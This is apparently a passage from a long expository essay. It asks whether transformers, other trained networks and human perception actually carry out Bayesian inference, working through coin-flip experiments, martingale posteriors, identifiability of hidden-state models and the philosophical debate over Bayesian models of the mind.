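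Some trained networks may work much like the hybrid. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to forecast coin flips. One learned from coins whose probability of heads was 0.2 or 0.8, equally often, and another from coins whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The counts of heads and tails are sufficient for forecasting in both cases, but the same counts lead to different forecasts. After ten straight heads, the exact forecast is 0.80 under the first prior and 0.92 under the second. On test coins of the first kind, the first network's total log loss over 256 forecasts was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For exact Bayesian forecasters with the two priors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

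Feder and Urbanke explain the match by dividing the calculation into two parts. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier parts of a sequence, can select and accumulate the statistics. Other layers then only have to learn a map from the statistics to a forecast, and the prior determines that map. This resembles a counter attached to a lookup table, though a network's learned map can also interpolate between its training cases.

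### Learned shortcuts

A system can also learn such a map from reward. Weisswange, Rothkopf and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Cue Integration as a Developmental Outcome of Reward Mediated Learning*, trained a small neural network to turn towards an object, using noisy visual and auditory signals of the object's position. The reward was highest for an exact hit and fell with distance. The network predicted a reward for each possible action and adjusted its connections whenever the prediction was wrong. It received no information about the prior, the noise or the reward rule.

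When both signals came from the same object, the spread of the network's errors closely matched that of an ideal Bayesian, who gives more weight to the more reliable signal. In a harder version, where the signals sometimes came from two separate objects, the network earned 46.6% of the maximum reward. A Bayesian who averaged over the one-object and two-object explanations earned 47.9%, and one who acted on the more probable explanation earned 47.0%. Always combining the signals earned 37.9%, and never combining them earned 41.6%. On trials where averaging and choosing called for different actions, averaging described the network's actions better. Weisswange and colleagues stress that the learner adapted to uncertainty "despite not performing explicit computations with uncertainties".

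This task is small enough for a lookup table. With 30 positions for each sense, there are only 900 pairs of signals, and a learner could store a predicted reward for every pair and action. But it would learn slowly. When Weisswange and colleagues changed the reliability of the visual signal during training, the network soon returned to near-optimal performance, whereas a table learner would have had to relearn almost every entry. The network recovers faster because it applies what it learns in one case to similar cases, which a learner can do to a greater or lesser degree.

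In amortised inference, researchers train such shortcuts deliberately. They draw values of the unknown quantities from a prior, simulate data for each, and train a network to map the data to an answer. Training takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes only one pass through the network, without weighing the hypotheses one by one. Feder and Urbanke credit Müller and colleagues with showing in 2022 that networks trained on samples from a prior learn to match the posterior's predictions.

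An amortised network resembles the table machine in doing much of its computation before the data arrive, but it can also handle data that never came up in training. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a table can reproduce any finite function but returns only what someone has put in. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. The paper's main example is a network that Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. After they removed a quarter of the possible games from its training data, the network still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on the full range. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the network is not a lookup table, but adds that such tests do not by themselves establish that a network uses representations.

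Memorisation is also compatible with Bayesian inference if the system memorises hypotheses rather than answers. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) compares trained networks with two ideal predictors. The "memorising" predictor has a prior confined to the tasks in the training set, and the "generalising" one has a prior over the whole family those tasks came from. Both predict by averaging over a posterior. Similarly, a forecaster that has memorised five possible biases of a coin can still update the probability of each after every flip, as the grid machine does.

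### Bayesian wind tunnels

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) introduces small prediction tasks, called Bayesian wind tunnels, to test for inference. The exact Bayesian answer in each task is known, and there are far too many possible cases for a model to memorise the answers.

One task uses a bijection, a one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The network receives pairs one at a time and predicts the output for the next input. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, possible bijections, and each sequence uses a new one. Agarwal and colleagues report 10^5 training sequences, although their schedule of 150,000 steps with 64 new sequences each implies nearly ten million. Either number is a negligible share of the possible bijections. On new bijections, the predictions of a transformer with 2.7 million parameters differed from the exact answer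 by an average of 8.2 × 10^-4 nats, about the same error as a forecast of 0.52 for a coin known to be fair. Nats here measure the divergence between two probability distributions, which is zero only if they are identical.

The other main task uses hidden Markov models, which move randomly among unobserved states and at each step emit a symbol with probabilities that depend on the state. At every step, the exact method calculates the probability of each state after the latest move, multiplies it by the probability that the state would emit the observed symbol, and rescales the results to sum to one. Agarwal and colleagues used five states and five symbols, drew new probabilities for every sequence, and encoded them at its start. The average divergence from the exact answer was 1.1 × 10^-4 nats.

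These results rule out a table over whole cases, but the bijection task has a simple solution. Suppose the network has received 17 pairs. Three outputs remain, and 3! = 6 bijections fit the data, each with a posterior probability of 1/6. Each remaining output is correct for the next input under two of the six, so its probability is 1/3. Crossing off the outputs already seen and dividing the probability equally among the rest gives the same answer. This requires only a record of which of the twenty outputs have been seen, not a posterior over 20! hypotheses. Even a table with an entry for every possible record would need only 2^20 entries, or about a million.

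Given the prior, the coin's counts determine the whole posterior over the bias, but the marks don't determine the posterior over bijections, because they record which outputs have appeared and not which input went with each. A system could therefore discard these pairings, and with them the posterior, and still give exact forecasts for every new input. A transformer need not discard them, since it can look back at the whole sequence. The one tested resembled the record machine in that it copied the earlier output almost perfectly when an input recurred.

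The hidden Markov task has no such obvious shortcut. Agarwal and colleagues trained the network on 20 steps and tested it on 50. Its average error in entropy, a measure of how uncertain a forecast is, rose from 7.5 × 10^-5 to 0.029 bits, with no sudden jump after step 20. A network of similar size with neither attention nor memory was off by about 0.4 bits at both lengths. The transformer's gradual loss of accuracy is good evidence that it learned an imperfect procedure that it can repeat at each step.

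Agarwal and colleagues also compared four types of network and added a recall task, in which the network is given a cue and must produce the item paired with it earlier.

| Network | Entropy error on bijections (bits) | Entropy error on hidden Markov models (bits) | Accuracy on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba, a recent design with a running memory | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
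| LSTM, an older design with a running memory | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP, with neither attention nor memory | 1.85 | 0.40 | about chance |

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to three abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying beliefs forward as the hidden state changes, and retrieving stored items by their content. The LSTM is nearly exact on bijections, which they explain by its keeping track of the outputs already seen, but it fails on hidden Markov models. A method that forecasts almost exactly in one task can evidently be useless in another. Agarwal and colleagues say the comparison shows what each design achieved under their training methods, not the limits of what it can do.

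Agarwal and colleagues write of "genuine" probabilistic inference, but they state that their claim is about the input-output function that the transformer computes. The forecasts support that claim well. Whether the network also has a posterior remains open, because excluding memorised answers rules out only one way of producing the right ones.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

In July 2026 Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, extended the method to cases where the network must also work out what kind of rule produced the data. In one task, the rule on the numbers 0 to 15 is equally likely to be a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps round after 15, or an arbitrary bijection. Suppose 3 goes to 7. Both kinds of rule gave this a probability of 1/16, so neither gains. If 5 then goes to 9, a rotation had made that certain,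 while an arbitrary bijection gave it a probability of only 1/15. The odds are now 15 to 1, and the posterior probability of a rotation is 0.9375. For the next input, the output that fits the rotation has a probability of

0.9375 + 0.0625/14 = 0.942,

because an arbitrary bijection could also produce it by chance.

Dalal and colleagues estimate a network's posterior for the rotation by running this formula backwards from its forecast. In the example, a forecast of 0.942 implies a posterior of 0.9375. Because the researchers do this calculation rather than the network, the result contains no evidence beyond the forecast, and a table of exact forecasts would get a perfect score.

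A transformer with 2.8 million parameters did fairly well on rotations, with an entropy error of 0.12 bits. It did better, at 0.011 bits, when the alternative to an arbitrary bijection was an involution, a rule that swaps numbers in pairs (if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3). Its implied posterior for the involution was off by only 0.004 on average. Dalal and colleagues anticipate the objection that the network is "just counting constraints", and reply that Bayesian model selection comes down to exactly that. Their formula supports this reply, because while the data still fit an involution, its posterior depends only on how many pairs have appeared and how many numbers have not yet come up on either side. But then a counter and a table with fewer than two hundred entries could also supply the posterior.

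The failures reveal more about the method the networks learned. When Dalal and colleagues replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, and gave the key at the start, the error on rotations rose to 1.28 bits. A network more than a hundred times larger did hardly better, at 1.17 bits. But involutions remained easy with changing symbols, and rotations became easy again when the symbols' meanings stayed fixed. Relabelling does not change the exact Bayesian answer as long as the key is given. Even with ordinary numbers, the networks also failed on rules of the form ax + b with wrap-around, which involve only one more operation than a rotation. This pattern suggests that the networks learned a collection of shortcuts, each tied to a particular structure, more than a general procedure for weighing hypotheses. Dalal and colleagues also looked inside one network that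 failed on rotations with changing symbols. Its attention to the key was no greater than if it had spread its attention evenly over the sequence, and removing the key did not change its error. They have not yet looked inside the networks that succeeded on involutions. Doing so could show whether such a network represents both kinds of rule or simply recognises pairs that swap.

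## If a system predicts well, which posterior does it have?

If a network's forecasts match the exact ones on sequences it can't have memorised, saying that it has learned the posterior behind them assumes that only one posterior fits them. Whether only one does depends on how many of the system's forecasts we know and on what we accept as a hypothesis.

### What minimising log loss guarantees

Draw many coins from the prior, keep those that have produced some particular history, such as a single head, and let b be the share of these that land heads next. This share is the Bayesian forecast, because coins of each bias appear in the group in proportion to their posterior probability. A forecaster that says q after this history has an average log loss of

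−b log q − (1 − b) log(1 − q).

The slope of this loss as q changes is (q − b)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below b and positive when q is above it. The loss is therefore lowest at q = b. For any other forecast, the excess loss is

b log(b/q) + (1 − b) log[(1 − b)/(1 − q)],

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from b. After a single head, for example, b is 2/3, and a forecaster who still says 1/2 loses an extra 0.057 nats on average. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, state the result for whole sequences: a predictor's expected excess loss over the Bayesian one is the sum of these divergences at every step.

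A system that reaches the minimum must therefore give the Bayesian forecast after every history that the prior makes possible. The proof does not cover histories that never come up in training, such as longer runs of flips, or how the system arrives at its forecasts. In an example from *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), several networks learned to predict the steps of a walker heading for a target on a grid. The best forecast depends only on the walker's position relative to the target and the time left. In a transformer, the first attention block extracted this information and later layers turned it into a forecast. Recurrent networks reached the same optimal loss but had no separate stage for extracting the information.

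### When the forecasts fix the prior

A single forecast of 2/3 fits many posteriors, but a rule that gives a forecast after every possible history is far more informative. Multiplying the probabilities the rule gives to each outcome in a sequence yields the probability of the whole sequence. Under the counting machine's rule, (s + 1)/(n + 2), heads-heads-tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails-heads-heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Reordering the flips never changes the probability under this rule, a property called exchangeability.

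Around 1930, Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of coin flips has the same distribution as flips of a coin whose fixed bias is drawn from some prior. If θ is the coin's probability of heads, the probability of a particular sequence of n flips with s heads is the average of θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s) under that prior. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) includes in its statement of the theorem that the prior is unique.

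Unbroken runs of heads show why. The probability of n heads in a row must equal the average of θ^n under the prior. Under the counting machine's rule, it is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

These averages, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are the moments of the prior, and no two distributions between 0 and 1 share all their moments. The uniform distribution has the moments 1/(n + 1). So if the hypotheses are fixed biases, only the uniform prior fits the rule, and that prior determines the posterior for every pair of counts.

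The table machine's list has a maximum length, so it fixes only some of the prior's moments. A prior that allows just two biases, 0.211 and 0.789 (exactly, 1/2 minus and plus 1/√12), with equal probability, gives the same forecasts as the uniform prior for the first three flips. After two heads, both give a 3/4 chance of heads on the next flip, but the posterior probability that the coin favours heads is 0.933 under the two-bias prior and 0.875 under the uniform one. The forecasts first differ at the fourth flip, where the chance of heads after three heads is 0.778 under the two-bias prior and 0.8 under the uniform one. A prior with five suitably chosen and weighted biases matches the uniform prior's forecasts for nine flips. A longer table rules out more priors, but no finite table rules out all but one.

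For finite sequences, exchangeability doesn't even guarantee that a prior exists. If you shuffle one red and one black card and turn both over, red-black and black-red are equally probable, so the sequence is exchangeable. But no mixture of coins can produce only these two results, because every coin has some chance of landing the same way twice.

A rule that depends only on the counts can also fail to be exchangeable. Suppose a machine keeps the same counts as the counting machine but squares the odds, so that it gives heads a probability of 0.8 after one head and 0.9 after two. It gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.04 and heads-tails-heads a probability of 0.05, so its forecasts cannot come from any prior over a fixed bias. *Exchangeable Processes* proves that dependence on past frequencies alone guarantees exchangeability if the process is also stationary, meaning that a pattern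 is as probable later in the sequence as at the start. The machine with squared odds is not stationary. Its overconfidence is a crude version of what Samanta and colleagues saw in larger language models.

### Posteriors built from forecasts

Statisticians have long been interested in working back from forecasts to parameters, an approach that *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) traces to de Finetti and Savage. In *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021), Fong, Holmes and Walker turned it into a general method that needs no prior or likelihood. They argue that uncertainty about a parameter comes from missing observations. For example, someone who had seen every flip a coin would ever make would know its bias, so a probability distribution over the missing flips determines a distribution over the bias.

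To sample from this distribution after seven heads in ten flips, we generate an eleventh flip that lands heads with probability 2/3, the current forecast. We treat the result as real data, recompute the forecast, generate a twelfth flip, and continue for thousands of flips. The share of heads settles near some value, which counts as one draw of the bias. Repeating the procedure from the original ten flips gives many draws. If the forecasts come from Bayesian inference, a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob implies that these draws follow the ordinary posterior, in this case Beta(8, 4).

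Looking even two flips ahead helps identify the posterior. The counting machine gives the next flip a 2/3 probability of heads both after seven heads in ten flips and after 67 in a hundred. But it gives two further heads a probability of 0.462 after the ten flips and 0.447 after the hundred. A coin known to have a bias of 2/3 would land heads twice with probability 0.444, and the excess over this figure in each case is the variance of the posterior.

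The counting machine has no formula for the probability that the coin favours heads, but it could estimate that probability if someone attached a random-number generator and a simulation program. After seven heads in ten tosses, the proportion of heads would settle above one half in about 89% of simulated runs. The forecasting rule therefore contains enough information to determine this probability, though the machine as built does not compute it.

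For the method to work, the forecasts must form a martingale, meaning that the average of the next forecast, weighted by the current one, equals the current forecast. After one head, the counting machine forecasts 2/3. Its next forecast is 3/4 with probability 2/3 and 1/2 with probability 1/3, and these average to 2/3. The machine with squared odds fails this condition. After one head it forecasts 0.8, but its next forecast averages 0.82, so under its own probabilities the forecast rises on average. If the condition holds at every step, the forecasts are certain to converge, and the distribution of their limit is the martingale posterior.

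As Fong and colleagues explain, the martingale condition is weaker than exchangeability. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/2 and moves its forecast a quarter of the way towards each outcome. Its forecasts form a martingale, but its forecast is 0.47 after heads-tails and 0.53 after tails-heads, so the order matters. Its martingale posterior puts all its weight on 0 and 1, because each new flip moves the forecast noticeably unless the forecast is already close to one of them. A forecast of 0.6 then corresponds to a 60% chance that the simulated flips end up as practically all heads and a 40% chance that they end up as practically all tails. The forecaster might do well on a coin whose bias drifts, yet hardly anyone would want to attribute this posterior to it.

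### Testing language models

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used the martingale condition to test whether language models' predictions could come from any such posterior. They gave each model, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, fifty flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The model then generated 25 or 100 more flips, which they compared with continuations generated by a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

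Most models passed on the shorter continuations, but failures were more common on the longer ones. GPT-4 was the main exception, failing even on the shorter ones. In a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues called the failures "introspective hallucinations", because a model changed its average prediction just by reading its own output. They concluded that the results falsified the hypothesis that these models learn from examples in a Bayesian way. They acknowledged that a language model could satisfy the condition only approximately, and that small errors would build up over long continuations.

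Even networks trained to give Bayesian forecasts violate the exact condition. *Position* (2025), a paper advocating networks trained on samples from a prior, reports that their forecasts became slightly too narrow over the first few simulated steps and then stabilised. According to *PFN-TS* (2026), two such networks for tabular data, TabPFN and TabICL, also violate the exact condition, although weaker conditions can still guarantee a limit. *TabMGP* (2025) nevertheless builds martingale posteriors from TabPFN. Almost any approximation to Bayes will fail an exact test, so the size of the violation is more informative.

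Chlon and colleagues measure that size in log loss. They accept that language models change their forecasts when someone reorders the same examples, which rules out exact Bayesian prediction for exchangeable data. But log loss counts only the forecasts a model actually makes. Chlon and colleagues mixed a small share of an even forecast into the models' forecasts to avoid extremes. With that adjustment, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had average excess losses of 0.020 and 0.011 bits per forecast after 256 flips. The larger figure is roughly what a forecaster would lose by giving heads a probability of 0.58 when the coin is known to be fair.

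This loss is small, but it is far larger than the differences that would identify a prior. After 180 heads in 256 flips, replacing the uniform prior with Beta(5, 5) changes the forecast from 0.702 to 0.695, which changes the expected loss by only about 0.0001 bits. Short runs reveal more about the prior. Chlon and colleagues found that the models' forecasts were closer to Bayesian ones than to the bare frequencies, especially when there were few examples.

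Gupta and colleagues attribute the errors in their coin tests mainly to miscalibrated priors, not to faulty updating. This explanation requires a model to have a definite prior that can be separated from its updates, but no prior over a fixed bias fits a model that discounts older flips, as theirs seemed to. Samanta and colleagues found that smaller models could give visibly different forecasts for the same flips depending on whether the flips arrived one at a time or in a single prompt. If the forecasting rule depends on the format, any prior derived from that rule does too.

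In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used ordinary questions instead of coins. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous sequence, and computed the exact probability it gave to each option. Averaged over many sequences, these probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift, and further training also reduced it. Kim and colleagues conclude that violations of the martingale property are largely temporary in this setting, though they note that stable averages are necessary for the property and do not prove that it holds.

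The mean of a martingale posterior must equal the model's initial forecast. If the probabilities drift early on before settling, the posterior obtained afterwards has a different mean from the model's first answer. It describes the model after it has read a series of its own answers, but most users query the model without those answers in its context.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same principle to models that reason in text. It measures how well a model's initial belief predicts the direction of later changes in that belief. A Bayesian's initial belief should be uncorrelated with those changes, because any change it could predict should already be part of the initial belief.

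### Different hypotheses, same forecasts

De Finetti's theorem gives a unique prior because it restricts the hypotheses to fixed biases. Without that restriction, any coherent predictor is trivially Bayesian. We can give all the prior probability to the single hypothesis that the flips follow the predictor's own forecasts, and the posterior then stays at 1. At the other extreme, we can treat each infinite sequence of flips as a separate hypothesis, and learning then only rules out sequences that the data contradict. For the counting machine, both descriptions give the same forecasts as the uniform prior over biases.

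Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*, note that every random process has infinitely many such representations, and propose that a natural one meets two requirements. Its hypotheses must be learnable, so that data eventually come close to revealing the true one, and sufficient for prediction, so that someone who knew the true one would gain nothing from the data. Complete sequences are not learnable, because no finite record reveals the rest of the sequence. The single hypothesis is not sufficient, because its forecasts still depend on the flips. Biases meet both requirements. Jackson and colleagues prove that exactly one representation does so if the dependence between distant observations fades in a certain way. This is a good reason to prefer biases when describing the process, but it doesn't show that a particular machine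 uses them.

The problem is worse when the hidden quantity keeps changing, as it does in the hidden Markov models that Agarwal and colleagues gave to transformers. An observer who sees only the symbols can keep a belief state, the posterior over the current hidden state. Some hidden Markov models let the symbol affect the next move, so in general the new probability of each state j, before rescaling, is

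the sum over all states i of (old probability of i) × (probability that i emits the symbol and moves to j).

A model with one hidden state can generate the flips of a fair coin, and so can a model with two states that each give heads half the time. Suppose the two-state model moves to state A after every head and to state B after every tail. After each flip, the observer's posterior puts all its probability on A or on B, depending on how the coin landed. In the one-state model, there is nothing to be uncertain about. In both models, the probability of heads on the next flip is always 1/2.

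Two models can make the same predictions but give different posteriors even when neither has a redundant extra state. Suppose someone repeatedly flips one of two coins, sometimes swapping it for the other after a flip. In the first model, the "strong" coins land heads with probability 3/4 and 1/4, and the chance of a swap is always 1/10. In the second, the "weak" coins land heads with probability 7/10 and 3/10, and the chance of a swap is 1/28 after a coin lands on its more likely side and 1/4 after it lands on the other. If both coins are equally likely to be flipped first, the two models give every sequence of heads and tails the same probability.

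| Flips so far | Probability of the heads-heavy coin (strong coins) | Probability of the heads-heavy coin (weak coins) | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| heads | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.600 |
| heads, heads | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.650 |
| heads, tails | 0.450 | 0.438 | 0.475 |

No amount of data would let an observer determine which pair is in use. Giving these forecasts perfectly does not commit a system to one column of beliefs over the other.

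In *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models of classical stochastic processes*, Riechers and Elliott (2025) study when two models generate the same process. For classical models, a finite check is enough. If two models with two hidden states each assign the same probability to every sequence of three outputs, they agree on all longer sequences. Riechers and Elliott extend this kind of check to models with quantum memory, and show how to convert any of these models into a standard form that depends only on the process.

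### States made of forecasts

The standard form uses predictive states, which describe a history by what it implies about the future and leave out hidden causes. Two histories lead to the same predictive state if they give every possible future sequence the same probability. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) states that optimal prediction needs "only the information the past reveals about the future". The fair coin has one predictive state, no matter how many hidden states its model includes.

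For the swapped coins, the forecast for the next flip turns out to determine all later forecasts, so this single number f can serve as the predictive state. After a head, f becomes

0.9 − 0.15/f,

and after a tail it becomes

0.1 + 0.15/(1 − f).

Starting from 0.5, the formulas give 0.6 after one head and 0.65 after two, as in the table. A machine that applied them would predict as well as anyone who reasoned about the strong coins or the weak ones, even if nothing in it referred to coins. Predicting more complicated processes takes several numbers, which can be the probabilities of a few future sequences.

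Riechers and Elliott point out that the state in the smallest standard model can't always be interpreted as a probability distribution over hidden states. Some of the numbers in that state may be negative, even though every probability it gives for observable symbols is valid. The smallest adequate summary of the past may therefore not be a posterior over any set of hidden causes.

### Networks trained on processes with no finite classical model

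In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (July 2025), Riechers, Elliott and Shai reported what networks learn in such cases. Building on a 2024 study that decoded belief states from transformers, they trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network to predict the next symbol in sequences from three processes.

The first process, Mess3, is a hidden Markov model with three hidden states, so its belief states lie in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. A single qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can generate the Bloch Walk, but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. After each history, the qubit's state is a point in a disc. Every point on the disc's rim is a state of maximum certainty, so the disc has no corners that could stand for a finite list of hidden states. No finite classical or quantum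 system can generate the Moon process, but a more general model, which physicists call post-quantum, describes it with a state of only three numbers.

After training the networks only on symbols, Riechers and colleagues looked for one linear map, plus a constant, that would convert each network's internal activity into the state of the smallest model. They found such a map for each of the three processes. To check the fit, they compared how similar each pair of histories was in the true states and in the decoded ones. Transformers and LSTMs reproduced these similarities with R² values between 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the Bloch Walk and the Moon, the same method did much worse at recovering the beliefs of a classical approximation that remembers only the last three symbols, with R² values between 0.36 and 0.56. Untrained networks also gave poor fits. *What Arranges Features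 in Activation Space?*, a follow-up presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports the same pattern across transformers and three types of recurrent network.

These networks run on ordinary computers, and "quantum" describes only the mathematical model whose states match their activity. The activity can match because it consists of nearly continuous numbers, which can represent a point in a disc as easily as one in a triangle. The networks had no information about the generators. Riechers and colleagues attribute the result to linear relations among forecasts. If the predictive state after one history is a weighted sum of the states after two others, its probability for each future is the same weighted sum of their probabilities for that future. The shape formed by the states therefore depends only on the process, up to a linear change of coordinates.

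Riechers and colleagues still describe the networks as effectively performing Bayesian updates over the hidden states of a world model. But they qualify the word "belief", noting that a predictive state always gives a probability distribution over possible futures but does not always correspond to one over hidden variables. In a post for a general audience, Simplex, the research organisation where Riechers and Shai work, says that these more general belief states are harder to interpret but "play the same computational role" as ordinary ones.

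That is a reasonable use of "belief", but it doesn't support the claim that such a network holds *the* posterior over hidden causes. The Bloch Walk has no finite list of causes for a posterior to cover. An infinite list is always possible, and one such list treats every predictive state as a hidden state. Under that description, an observer who knows the full history is always certain of the hidden state, so the network is never uncertain about causes.

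The claim is doubtful even for classical processes. In the swapped-coin example, the probability of the heads-heavy strong coin is always 0.1 plus 0.8 times the probability of the heads-heavy weak coin. If a linear map recovers one of these posteriors from a network's activity, another linear map recovers the other equally well. This would be evidence that the network encodes a forecast of 0.6 after one head, but it could not show whether the network gives its heads-heavy coin a probability of 0.7 or 0.75, or whether it represents any coins.

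## Does the success of Bayesian models of the mind show that the mind performs inference?

A similar question arises about people. Bayesian models predict how people see, reach and find their way, but cognitive scientists disagree about whether this success is evidence that the mind represents posteriors. Rescorla describes a typical model of perception, in which a prior, a likelihood and sensory input together cause an approximate posterior, which then causes an estimate. Realists think this causal chain roughly describes what happens in the perceiver, while instrumentalists accept only the model's mapping from input to estimate.

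### A ridge seen and felt

In *Bayes in the Brain* (2012), Colombo and Seriès argued for instrumentalism by examining a well-known experiment. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had asked people to judge which of two ridges was taller, using touch alone, sight alone, or both. They varied the noise in the visual display across four levels. They then used the spread of people's judgements with each sense alone to calculate how well a Bayesian would do with both.

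Suppose touch gives a height T with variance σT², and sight gives a height V with variance σV². If the errors are independent and Gaussian and the prior is flat, the posterior is also Gaussian, with mean

(σV² × T + σT² × V) / (σT² + σV²)

and variance

(σT² × σV²) / (σT² + σV²).

If touch gives 50 mm with a variance of 4, and sight gives 55 mm with a variance of 1, the combined estimate is 54 mm with a variance of 0.8. If more noise raises the visual variance to 4, the estimate moves to 52.5 mm and its variance rises to 2. When people used both senses, their judgements were about as precise as the formula predicted.

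Colombo and Seriès accept that people in this task behave as if they were Bayesian. But they point out that Ernst and Banks derived the prediction from what a good estimator should do, without using any data about how sight or touch works. Other methods, such as regression or a lookup table, could produce the same estimates without representing probabilities. In *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?*, Zednik and Jäkel (2014) cite the vision scientists Maloney and Mamassian for a more specific version of this point. Any observer who adds the two cues with the right weights will match the Bayesian, regardless of how they got the weights. With four levels of visual noise, the observer needs only four pairs of weights to do this.

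This instrumentalism is provisional. Colombo and Seriès say we could learn that the brain is Bayesian if the models came to predict both people's performance and features of the neural mechanisms.

### The argument from explanatory success

Rescorla defends realism by arguing that if a theory explains a range of findings well, we have some reason to think it is at least approximately true. This is why most people who accept modern physics believe in subatomic particles, and he sees no reason to treat psychology differently. He finds the strongest cases in perception and the control of movement, and doesn't claim that every mental process is Bayesian.

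One of his examples comes from a 2018 study by Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues. People moved towards a target in a virtual world, judging their progress from the way the scene flowed past them, and they tended to overshoot. One explanation is that the brain's running total of distance decays over time, so people underestimate how far they have gone. Another is that a prior favouring slow speeds makes them underestimate how fast they are going.

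The two explanations predict different results when the scene contains fewer visual elements and the flow becomes a less reliable guide. Suppose the prior over speed is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 9, and the measurement has variance 1. The estimated speed is then 9/10 of the true speed, and a person has to travel 111 metres to think she has covered 100. If the measurement's variance rises to 3, the fraction falls to 9/12, and she has to travel 133 metres. A leak would have the same effect whether the flow was reliable or not. In the experiment, people overshot more when the flow was degraded. The Bayesian model also explained why they undershot very distant targets. Uncertainty about position grows with distance, and when it is large enough, stopping early gives the best chance of being near the target.

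A non-Bayesian could add a rule that people trust the flow less when it is sparse, but that would be an extra assumption. In the Bayesian model, the result follows from the same prior that explained the original overshoot. Rescorla has this kind of success in mind, and it is better evidence than a good fit to one set of judgements.

Some critics object that the models do not explain where their priors come from. Rescorla replies that Newton did not explain why objects have the masses they have, and that Darwin had no idea how heredity worked. This is a good defence of a prior that goes on to predict something new, as the slow-speed prior did, but a weaker one if a researcher chose the prior to fit the result it is supposed to explain. The size–weight illusion is a difficult case. The smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, although people expect larger objects to be heavier. Some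 researchers called the illusion "anti-Bayesian", but Rescorla cites a later Bayesian model that explains it through people's estimates of relative density. That explanation may be right, but it also shows how much freedom a modeller has after seeing the data.

### Other ways to handle uncertainty

Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, recommend agnosticism. They agree that minds have to cope with uncertainty, but deny that this favours Bayesian models, because several other formal theories also describe how to cope with it. They argue that the Bayesian approach is not simpler, more unifying or more rational than these alternatives, and that it is debatable whether the evidence supports it better.

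One alternative, possibility theory, takes the possibility of "A or B" to be the larger of the possibilities of A and B, which needs less computation. Another, imprecise probability, replaces a single degree of belief with a range. This helps explain a choice Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds fifty red and fifty black balls, and another holds a hundred red and black balls in unknown proportions. Within either urn, most people are indifferent between betting on red and on black, which suggests that they give each color a probability of 1/2. Yet most would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second. No single assignment of probabilities accounts for this if only the chance of winning matters. Someone who gives the unknown urn a range of probabilities and judges each bet by its worst case would make these choices.

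A third alternative uses the mathematics of quantum theory. Conte and colleagues asked one group how they saw an ambiguous picture, and asked another group the same question after they had judged a different ambiguous picture. Under the ordinary laws of probability, averaging the second group's answers over what they saw in the earlier picture should give the first group's result, but it didn't. Quantum probability allows one judgement to interfere with the next. A Bayesian can reply that looking at the earlier picture changes the viewer. Colombo and colleagues grant that adjusted likelihoods could accommodate the result, but they worry that such adjustments are ad hoc.

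Rescorla answers some of the other evidence by noting that many famous errors, such as judging that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, involve explicit questions about probability. He compares a person who answers these questions badly to a student who fails a logic class. Failing the class is hardly evidence that the student never reasons deductively.

Colombo and colleagues also use Bayes' rule against quick acceptance of Bayesian realism. Let h be the prior probability that the Bayesian theory is true, and suppose the theory entails some piece of evidence that would have probability α if the theory were false. The posterior probability of the theory is then

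h / [h + α(1 − h)].

The prior depends on the competition. Let a be the probability that the evidence has an alternative explanation, and β the probability that the Bayesian theory is true even so. If there is no alternative, the Bayesian theory must be true, so

h = aβ + (1 − a).

With a at 0.9 and β at 0.2, for example, h is 0.28. If α is 0.8, one success raises it only to 0.33. Ten independent successes would raise it to 0.78, so a theory that explains many phenomena can still become credible. But the successes may not be independent, and the theory may only make them probable. If it gives each one a probability of 0.9, ten successes raise the posterior only to 0.56. These numbers are invented, and a realist would choose others, but the calculation shows how much the posterior depends on whether the alternatives can explain the same findings. Colombo and colleagues show that the alternatives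 exist and handle some awkward cases, but they do not offer a rival model of navigation that predicts the effect of degraded flow.

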